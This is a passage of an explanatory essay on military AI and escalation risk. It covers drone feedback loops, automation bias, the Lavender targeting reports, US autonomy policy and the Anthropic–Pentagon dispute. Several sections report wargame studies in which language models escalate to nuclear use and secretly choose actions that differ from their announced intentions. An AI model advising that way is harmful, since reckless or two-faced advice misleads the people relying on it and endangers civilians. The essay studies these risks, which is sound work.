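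An uncrewed ship might turn because of a jammed navigation signal, a fault, or a rule for avoiding collisions. Suppose a patrol drone loses its satellite signal and strays into a rival's waters. The rival takes this for a deliberate probe and puts its missile batteries on alert. The drone's owner, who doesn't yet know about the fault, sees no reason for the alert and puts its own forces on alert. Both governments are in full control of their decisions but have misunderstood what happened.

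Explaining that an incident was caused by a malfunction may not help, because a state that was deliberately probing its rival's defences would say the same thing. The more often autonomous systems malfunction, the more plausible that excuse becomes and the less a rival learns from it. A hotline would let the two sides talk, but each would still have to decide whether to believe the other.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

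A commander can also hit something more important than intended. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, examined this danger in "Escalation through Entanglement" (2018). Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they depend on the same equipment, or sit so close together that an attack on one threatens the other. The Chinese missile that can carry either kind of warhead is one example, but Acton was mainly concerned with command and warning systems.

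The American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles can also detect conventional ones and help missile defences to intercept them. In a war over Taiwan, China would have a conventional reason to blind those satellites, since more of its missiles would then get through. But Washington would also lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack. It might conclude that China was preparing one, or decide to act before it lost the rest. In 2018 the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. China could therefore cross an American nuclear threshold while trying to win a conventional battle.

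AI could make this mistake more likely. Software that ranks targets by their value in a conventional campaign would rightly place such satellites, radars and communication links near the top. A careful officer might check every entry and still miss the problem. States keep the layout of their nuclear command systems secret, so both the officer and the software may lack the information that would have stopped the attack.

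Cyber operations raise the same difficulty earlier in a crisis. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network often cannot tell whether the intruder came to copy files or to disable the network later. If AI lets states search many more networks at once, they will probably break into more nuclear command networks by accident.

### From flash crash to flash war

A flash war would leave people almost no time to react, whereas the mistakes described so far leave them some, even if only minutes. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash", which showed that harmless-looking rules can combine badly even when people have chosen every one of them.

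On 6 May 2010, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to a report American regulators published that September. The program was set to target 9% of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts, then passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, which pushed prices down further. The fall in the futures market stopped after the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

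Two fleets of armed drones could produce a similar loop. If one side's drones answer each incoming shot with $a$ shots on average, and the other side's with $b$, each exchange of one reply per side multiplies the fire by $ab$. If both numbers are 0.8, a single accidental shot leads to about five shots in all before the firing dies out. If both are 1.2 and each reply takes two seconds, the fire grows about 38 times in ten exchanges, or 40 seconds. Each admiral might call 1.2 a firm but measured response, and neither may know the other's number.

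Because the formula depends only on the product of the two sides' return rates, one cautious side can stop the spiral alone. If one side's drones return 1.5 shots for each one they receive and the other's return 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. The cautious side would have to accept heavier losses in the meantime, which is hard to order when a fleet is under fire.

Drones run out of ammunition and need time to cross the water, so physical combat will rarely move as fast as market trading, although cyberattacks might. But fighting is harder to stop and reverse, because no authority can pause both navies as an exchange can pause trading, and the sinking of a ship can't be cancelled like a trade.

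### What happened when people played it out

Researchers have looked for some of these mechanisms in wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which experts played out a future confrontation in East Asia between states with many autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation the players had not intended. Some players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. This signal was risky because a rival cannot see a software setting, and the weapons may react before anyone has understood the warning.

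The RAND researchers distinguished who makes the decisions from who is physically in danger. They suggested that the risk of escalation might be lowest in a confrontation between uncrewed forces, with humans making the decisions. The game was played once, by people who had never fought such a war, so it can show that a sequence of events is possible but not how likely it is.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let researchers run many more war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. They tested five models ten times each in three scenarios: a neutral setting, the aftermath of an invasion, and the aftermath of a cyberattack. According to *AI Researchers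 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models produced rare bursts of violence, a few of which included nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that its developers had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and then asked language models to simulate such teams. People and models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to what it chose. This gives governments reason to doubt that such a model could predict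 how a particular rival would act.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The models in those two studies are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer ones against each other, though these have also been superseded: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, each as the leader of a nuclear power loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

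In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or went beyond it. The figures for each model were:

| Model | Reached limited nuclear use or higher | Threatened strategic attack or went higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | One game, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Two games, both through simulated accidents |

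The 95% figure may slightly overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because it includes every choice from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the higher options were threats against cities rather than attacks.

The models rarely backed down. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one. GPT-5.2 went as far as limited nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's caution as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

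Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered tactical nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited" to military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out war. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that both accidental wars ended their games immediately, so the other side never had a chance to learn of the mistake. The post also criticises Payne for writing that GPT-5.2 was "willing" to start all-out war, when it had chosen less extreme moves both times.

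### Does the danger come from the models or the games?

The rules of Payne's game gave the models a reason to escalate. The side that escalated further each turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. A side that launched an all-out nuclear attack could therefore win before its victim replied. The game largely left out second-strike capability, so the victim's surviving submarines could not retaliate afterwards. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn.

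Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario stated that the side striking first would probably survive and dominate, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another described defeat as the destruction of the state. These were also the scenarios with deadlines, so, as Payne acknowledges, it is hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested a different set-up at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players ran two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.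 The researchers ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

The result is less reassuring than it first looks, because a government in a crisis would ask its AI adviser how to get its way in the dispute rather than leave the adviser to choose its own goals. In the third version, that kind of instruction preceded nuclear use.

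The training texts may be partly to blame. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that models learn strategy from a literature that covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn from the exaggeration and miss most of the doubts.

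Newer studies suggest that small changes can alter a model's advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changes models' decisions. Payne's games were all in English, so Touchent compared English with Japanese in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

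Panda and Reddie are right that games between models provide evidence about models, but little about how people would behave in a nuclear war. A model suffers no loss when a city in the game is destroyed, and it may treat the crisis as a puzzle with a winning move. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts of war. But human players have no real cities at stake either, and armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to find weaknesses in their plans.

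The simulations are most informative about the quality of the advice a human in charge might receive. Suppose a model recommends restraint nine times out of ten and a strike the tenth time. An officer who asks once sees one confident answer and no sign that another run might have reversed it. If staff in two governments ask such a model ten times in total, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is advised to strike. Asking more times would reveal this inconsistency, but not a bias that affects every answer. League and Dawson compare repeatedly asking a biased model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

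### How AI could steady a crisis

Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid these dangers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that many gloomy scenarios require armed forces to act against their own interest in controlling escalation. Difficulty validating AI in critical systems is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the American armed forces. Awareness of the risks could make governments more careful about where they use AI.

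The danger may also change as the technology matures. The paper describes an early period of hype, when people trust a system more than it deserves, and a possible later period, when the system has improved and people trust it too little. The analyst with the ship's manifest trusted the system too much. A future officer could make the opposite mistake and ignore a good warning system that correctly identifies an alarm as false.

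Better warning is probably the most valuable use of AI in a crisis. In 1983, an alarm sounded in Stanislav Petrov's bunker because Soviet satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Software that compared satellite images with weather, radar and the usual appearance of a launch might have rejected the alarm within seconds. When a government fears a surprise attack, AI can also watch the rival's bases continuously and show that nothing is happening there. Even the Chinese ship might have caused no trouble if someone had told a separate system to look for innocent explanations of the cargo, and a person had then checked the evidence.

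Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If a long-range missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and software cuts the time needed to assess a warning from eight minutes to three, the leader gains five minutes to think or call the other side. But if armed forces use those five minutes to strike earlier, the software shortens the crisis.

Uncrewed weapons may help limit escalation because nobody dies when they are lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if a crew had died. An Iranian commander said afterwards that his forces could also have hit an American plane with 35 people aboard, but had chosen not to.

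Iran spared the plane with people in it and fired at the drone, so the absence of a crew may have made the attack easier to order as well as easier to forgive. In wargames with national security professionals, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to use and shoot down drones than crewed aircraft, but escalated less after losing a drone. Drones could therefore make a crisis safer or more dangerous overall, depending on whether the lower risk of each incident outweighs the greater number of incidents.

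Uncrewed forces may also deter less than crewed ones, as players in the RAND game suggested. A government that sinks a ship with 300 sailors aboard has to expect a war, but it may sink an uncrewed ship expecting to get away with it.

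## Does human control survive the competition for speed?

In the crises described so far, people made almost all the important decisions, though some of them badly. Critics of the limited race doubt that this will last. They argue that a commander who insists on approving every shot will lose to one who doesn't, so rivals will remove people from decisions even if neither side wants to. The race could then lose human control, one of its two limits, while AI is still far from superintelligence.

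### Combat too fast for people

Chinese military writers named this prospect the battlefield "singularity". After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) held high-level seminars on what the match meant for war, and some of its thinkers came to expect a singularity. Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, thought humans would no longer be able to keep up with the changing situation and would have to leave most decisions to machines.

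*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) presented this thinking to English-speaking readers. These writers imagine commanders moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they keep ultimate authority without taking part in each combat decision. Kania uses "AI" to mean narrow AI. A machine can outpace an officer if it is fast and good enough at a few tasks, such as tracking targets and assigning weapons to them, even if it is bad at everything else.

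Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the idea better known. *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, describes battle tactics that change too fast for people to follow. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagined swarms of thousands of drones along an entire front, finding targets and reacting to each other. People would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in real time.

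Because of its name, a battlefield singularity is easily confused with Vinge's singularity, but it doesn't require a machine that improves itself, and it might last only as long as the battle. Scharre worries mainly about how anyone would control escalation in such a war, or end it.

### Which decisions have to be fast?

People fell behind machines decades ago in one narrow task, defending warships against missiles. Warships have had automatic defences such as the Phalanx since at least the 1980s.

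Suppose a ship's radar picks up a low-flying missile as it comes over the horizon at distance $D$. The missile flies at speed $v$, and the ship has to hit it at a distance of at least $d$. The ship's interceptor flies at speed $u$, and its computers need $m$ seconds to track the target and aim. The time left for a person to decide is

$$t = \frac{D - d}{v} - \frac{d}{u} - m.$$

Let $D$ be 25 km, $d$ 5 km, $u$ 900 metres per second and $m$ 5 seconds. The officer has 56 seconds to approve a shot at a missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, but less than 12 seconds for one flying at 900 metres per second. If each approval takes 10 seconds and eight missiles arrive together, the officer can approve shots at five of the slower missiles but only one of the faster ones. An attacker can also overwhelm the officer by sending more of the slower missiles.

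Other decisions in the same battle have very different deadlines:

| Decision | Rough time available |
|---|---|
| Shoot at an incoming missile | Seconds |
| Hit the truck that launched it | Minutes, before the truck drives away |
| Switch the ship's defences to automatic | Hours, before the ship enters dangerous waters |
| Bomb the port that supplies the trucks | Hours or days, since the port cannot move |
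| Widen the war to another country | Days or longer |

Faster weapons mainly affect the first two rows. A government might still want to bomb the port quickly, but it won't lose the ship by taking an hour to decide. The main exception is a leader's decision whether to launch nuclear missiles before an incoming attack destroys them.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that people exercise their judgment when they authorise force, before they deploy a weapon, and that talk of "loops" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons often lack. An officer who switches a ship's defences to automatic has exercised judgment about where, when and against what the machine may fire.

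Deciding in advance is risky because the officer has to foresee what might fly past. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust it.

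### Why one side cannot easily hold back

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if competitors chose "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Frank Kendall, when secretary of the air force, said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, quote Kendall to support their claim that the United States must lead in "empowered military AI", systems that make lethal decisions independently. They expect overloaded officers to take risky shortcuts that undermine the machines they are supposed to supervise.

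The competitive argument is another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two armed drone boats meet and whichever fires first wins. If both sides require human approval, each wins half the time. A side that drops the requirement wins nearly every duel against one that keeps it. If both drop it, each again wins half the time. So dropping the requirement raises a side's chance of winning by nearly 50 percentage points, whatever the other side does.

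The cost is the mistakes that a person would have caught. If a fraction $x$ of encounters ends in such a mistake, and each mistake is as bad as losing $k$ duels, dropping approval pays when

$$xk < 0.5.$$

If mistakes happen in 2% of encounters and each is as bad as losing ten duels, the expected loss is only 0.2 duels per encounter. Both sides drop human approval and end up worse off, because they win no more often than before and make more mistakes.

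But if a mistake could sink a neutral ferry and bring another country into the war, it might be as bad as losing 50 duels. The expected loss from mistakes would then be 1 duel, and each side would keep human approval even against a faster enemy. If better software reduced mistakes to 0.5%, however, the expected loss would fall to 0.25, and each side would do better to drop approval even with the ferry nearby. More reliable software therefore makes each decision safer but also gives armed forces a reason to delegate more decisions.

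The model overstates the value of speed, because the first shot rarely decides a fight. Decoys, armour or longer-range sensors can make up for a slow decision. The model also assumes that both sides know how often the machine is wrong, but a government that badly wants a faster weapon may convince itself that errors are very rare.

Hill and Gerras think authoritarian rivals have additional reasons to delegate to machines. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could make up for a shortage of recruits. Their rulers may also fear a coup, and drones would not take part in one. However, the same fear could lead them to keep machines under tight control. Kania found that PLA commanders tend to centralise decisions and distrust their subordinates, sometimes bypassing several levels of command to direct a small unit themselves. That habit might make AI attractive as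 a substitute for officers whom leaders consider unreliable, or it might make leaders just as unwilling to delegate to AI.

CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that most Chinese military writers expect people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but to exert only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. Many draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. This is somewhat reassuring about the decisions in the lower rows of the table, but what officers write in peacetime is weak evidence of what they would do if they were losing a war.

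### Twenty seconds for each target

In Gaza, human approval seems to have weakened even though no physical constraint forced decisions within seconds. For *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and adding nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval".

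The officers said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the software right about 90% of the time, and that the army then approved it for wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, the software had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The account depends on anonymous sources, but several of them described similar practices.

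Unlike an incoming missile, the people on the list were not going to strike within a minute. By the officers' account, the army often struck them at home at night. The pressure to move fast came from commanders who wanted more targets. A rule requiring human approval would have changed little, because by this account a human already approved each strike.

Experiments on automation bias help explain how such approval becomes a formality. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew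 to be reliable contradicted it.

If officers behaved like those students, they would approve 65% of the machine's mistakes. If the machine were wrong about ten targets in a hundred, they would approve about six or seven of those ten. This is a rough illustration, since a student in a simulator has much less at stake than an officer. But the officer also has commanders asking for more targets, and may never learn which approvals were wrong.

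Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a more military task, identifying aircraft. Participants could change their answers after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. A short training course might therefore make an officer more likely to trust AI too much, though the participants were members of the public and the study did not test training.

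### Jamming in Ukraine, secrecy in Iran

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. When Scharre spoke to Rodriguez, both armies had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but people controlled most of them remotely, and the drones hardly worked together. But the Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*.

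Jamming has been the strongest pressure towards autonomy in Ukraine. Pilots often lose the radio link in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight and can no longer steer it. Both sides have therefore added software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and flies the rest of the way alone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) estimates that this guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

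This is a modest loss of control because a person still chooses the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank. The next step, letting the drone find its own target where no radio signal can reach it, uses much of the same equipment. An army would face this pressure to automate even if its pilots had unlimited time to decide.

The 2026 US war with Iran has produced less public evidence about human approval. In March, The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's Claude "in support of" its bombing campaign, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. That support could range from translating messages to ranking targets. The report does not show that Claude selected any particular target or that AI caused any of the disputed strikes.

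Armed forces can strike the wrong target without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. An investigator trying to establish AI's part in a bad strike would need to know what the software recommended, what the officer saw and how long the officer spent on it. Armed forces rarely release these records. The false report about the Chinese ship, from the same war, is more informative than most accounts of the bombing because sources described who had used AI and when someone finally checked.

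### What American rules require

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version explains what level is appropriate, as the Arms Control Association pointed out after the revision.

Even American officers have misread the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the directive contains no such requirement. The directive lets a weapon choose and attack targets on its own if the weapon passes the Pentagon's tests and reviews.

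The directive mostly requires weapons to be predictable. They have to work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow people to terminate an engagement, as Senator Ruben Gallego summarised in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego (2026)). Senior officials must also approve the most autonomous lethal weapons before development and again before use. Supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's automatic mode, are exempt from that review.

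It is unclear how often the senior review has been used. Breaking Defense (2023) concluded from official statements that either no proposed weapon had needed the review or any that did had received a waiver, which the deputy secretary may grant for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It had hoped for a binding limit, but the directive is a policy that the department can rewrite.

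The June 2026 presidential memorandum that calls for "steerable" AI gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the memorandum as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. Gallego asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. An annual review might keep the rules up to date with the technology, but it would also give each administration a regular chance to loosen them.

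A better definition might matter as much as a stricter rule. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the dispute to disagreement about what "autonomous weapon" means. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. This would cover software like that described in Gaza, which doesn't fire anything but may influence who dies more than the bomb's guidance does.

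Congress has begun to intervene. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, June 2026). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees in January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), which should improve the prospects of such rules.

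The competition for speed now extends to legal reviews of weapons. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using them. The memo does not change the rules for operating the weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

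In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, but people cannot correct a weapon's errors in use unless someone is watching for them.

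### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract when the two sides began negotiating the use of Claude on GenAI.mil in September 2025. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

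Anthropic and the Pentagon were both worried about control of military AI. Amodei objected that present AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which leaves room for a different answer later. Anthropic feared that a machine would kill the wrong people without anyone stopping it. The Pentagon thought a private company should not be able to constrain military action. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's lawyers also warned that Anthropic's restrictions might disable military systems during an operation.

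In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label is meant for firms that might expose military systems to sabotage, and the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's views and blocked a government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

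Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

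Whatever the court decides, other suppliers have already seen what refusing the Pentagon may cost them. Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, far more than its $200 million contract. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, so it did not depend on any one company's consent. Anthropic also wanted its contract to guarantee a limit that the government otherwise controls through Directive 3000.09, which it can waive or rewrite. An impatient defense secretary would find a company's limit harder to remove, but it would let unelected executives decide what a democracy's armed forces may do.

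### Can commanders keep the decisions that matter?

Commanders may be the best protection for human control, since they dislike weapons they cannot control. Senior American officers commonly talk as if a human in the loop were official policy, and Scharre attributes this to healthy scepticism about systems that sometimes get things wrong. Armed forces are also conservative, because they cannot be sure what works until they fight. Cavalry officers were unenthusiastic about tanks but eventually got them, and Scharre expects battlefield results to settle the question of human control too.

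Scharre thinks the shift to machine-speed war will take several decades. The drones in Ukraine support that estimate, since mass-producing them has proved much easier than coordinating thousands of them in combat. Armed forces also have to buy new equipment, retrain people and reorganise units. The forecast dates from October 2025, however, and AI has advanced quickly since. Several decades may be a fair guess for armies, but cyberwar will probably change sooner, perhaps much sooner, because software needs no factories and already attacks and defends faster than people can follow.

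Even if the shift comes early, commanders could reserve their approval for the acts most likely to widen a war. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) proposes moving authority between people and machines as a battle changes. People would stay in the loop for decisions that commit a country or risk escalation, and on the loop where speed matters more. They would also set the goals and thresholds within which machines operate, a role the paper calls "near the loop". This fits the timing table, because most of the gravest decisions have the longest deadlines.

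The difficulty comes when an escalatory decision is also urgent. Suppose a fleet may destroy missiles in flight but needs approval from the capital to hit launchers on the enemy's mainland. One launcher fires a missile every minute, and an answer takes ten minutes. The fleet can wait if it can shoot down or survive ten missiles. If it expects to lose a ship to the third, it will ask for permission in advance, and the software that identifies the launcher will then decide whether to strike the mainland. Better defences, decoys and spare ships would give the capital time to answer without making any weapon more autonomous.

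## Can the AI that armed forces want be kept narrow?

Leaders with ten minutes to answer their fleet still rely on software to describe the battle and suggest what to do. The search for better advice makes it harder to limit how capable the AI becomes, just as the need for speed makes it harder to keep humans in control. A navy that only wants to win at sea may find that its best planner is a model that can also write software, read diplomatic cables and break into networks. If so, improving the planner would also mean moving towards AGI.

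### Where specialised systems are enough

Military AI used to be mostly narrow, with engineers designing each system for one constrained task. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video automatically. Its software does much the same job as a program that tags holiday photos. Horowitz thought that if civilian and military AI stayed this similar, the technology would spread quickly between armed forces and no state would keep a lead for long.

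Guidance still suits a narrow system. A drone diving at 50 metres per second can't wait for an answer from a large model in a distant datacentre, and jamming may have cut the link anyway. The guidance software on Ukrainian drones has to recognise a vehicle but doesn't have to infer why it is there.

Narrow systems are also easier to test. Engineers can show a drone's camera thousands of tanks, tractors and decoys, in snow and in smoke, and count the mistakes. Nobody can draw up a similar set of tests for a system that plans campaigns, because a campaign can depend on almost anything, including a dockworkers' strike.

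Intelligence work is just as broad. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship needed a system that could combine very different kinds of evidence. An image classifier could not have made the chatbot's mistake, but only because it cannot combine evidence in this way.

### OpenAI's case for general models

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) accept that specialised models are already changing warfare, but they think more general models "may have the greatest potential" to transform security. They also think the boundary between the two is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. They point out that the technologies that shifted power between states were often not weapons. Clockmakers developed the marine chronometer to help merchant ships work out their longitude, but it also let European navies reach countries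 that had been safe from them.

A small improvement in planning could bring a sudden military advantage. Suppose an army moves its fuel forward to support an attack. The move looks good for five decisions, but on the sixth the enemy cuts the only road back. An army whose planning software reliably looks only five decisions ahead would fall into this trap, while an enemy who can look six ahead could set it. The strategic computers in Lem's fiction competed in this way.

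A specialised program can also look many moves ahead, as chess programs do. But chess has fixed rules, while the steps of a military trap may involve fuel supplies, weather and an ally's elections. This difference is the best reason to expect general models to do better at this kind of work.

Models have also tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together. Pruet and colleagues expect that if this continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will reach many of them first. An army that buys a model because it is better at planning would then get one that is also better at hacking, even if it didn't want that.

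OpenAI sells general models, and the paper does not test them against specialised ones. Its claim about the potential of general models is a judgment, informed by history and by interviews with senior security officials. One of those officials, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, thought AI's military impact would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that can't do so to a guest at a feast who can't open their mouth. For some years, an army may gain more from a good guidance chip than from a brilliant AI planner it doesn't know how to use.

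The paper also describes "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as cybersecurity. Such an AI could give a state a sudden advantage while falling well short of AGI. Keeping AI narrow therefore doesn't guarantee the small steps that make a limited race safer.

### Why tools may turn into agents

A model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still only answer questions. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system "tool" AI, using the term in a somewhat different sense from Tegmark's. Karnofsky's tool works out which action would best serve a purpose and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with routes, whereas an agent also carries out the action.

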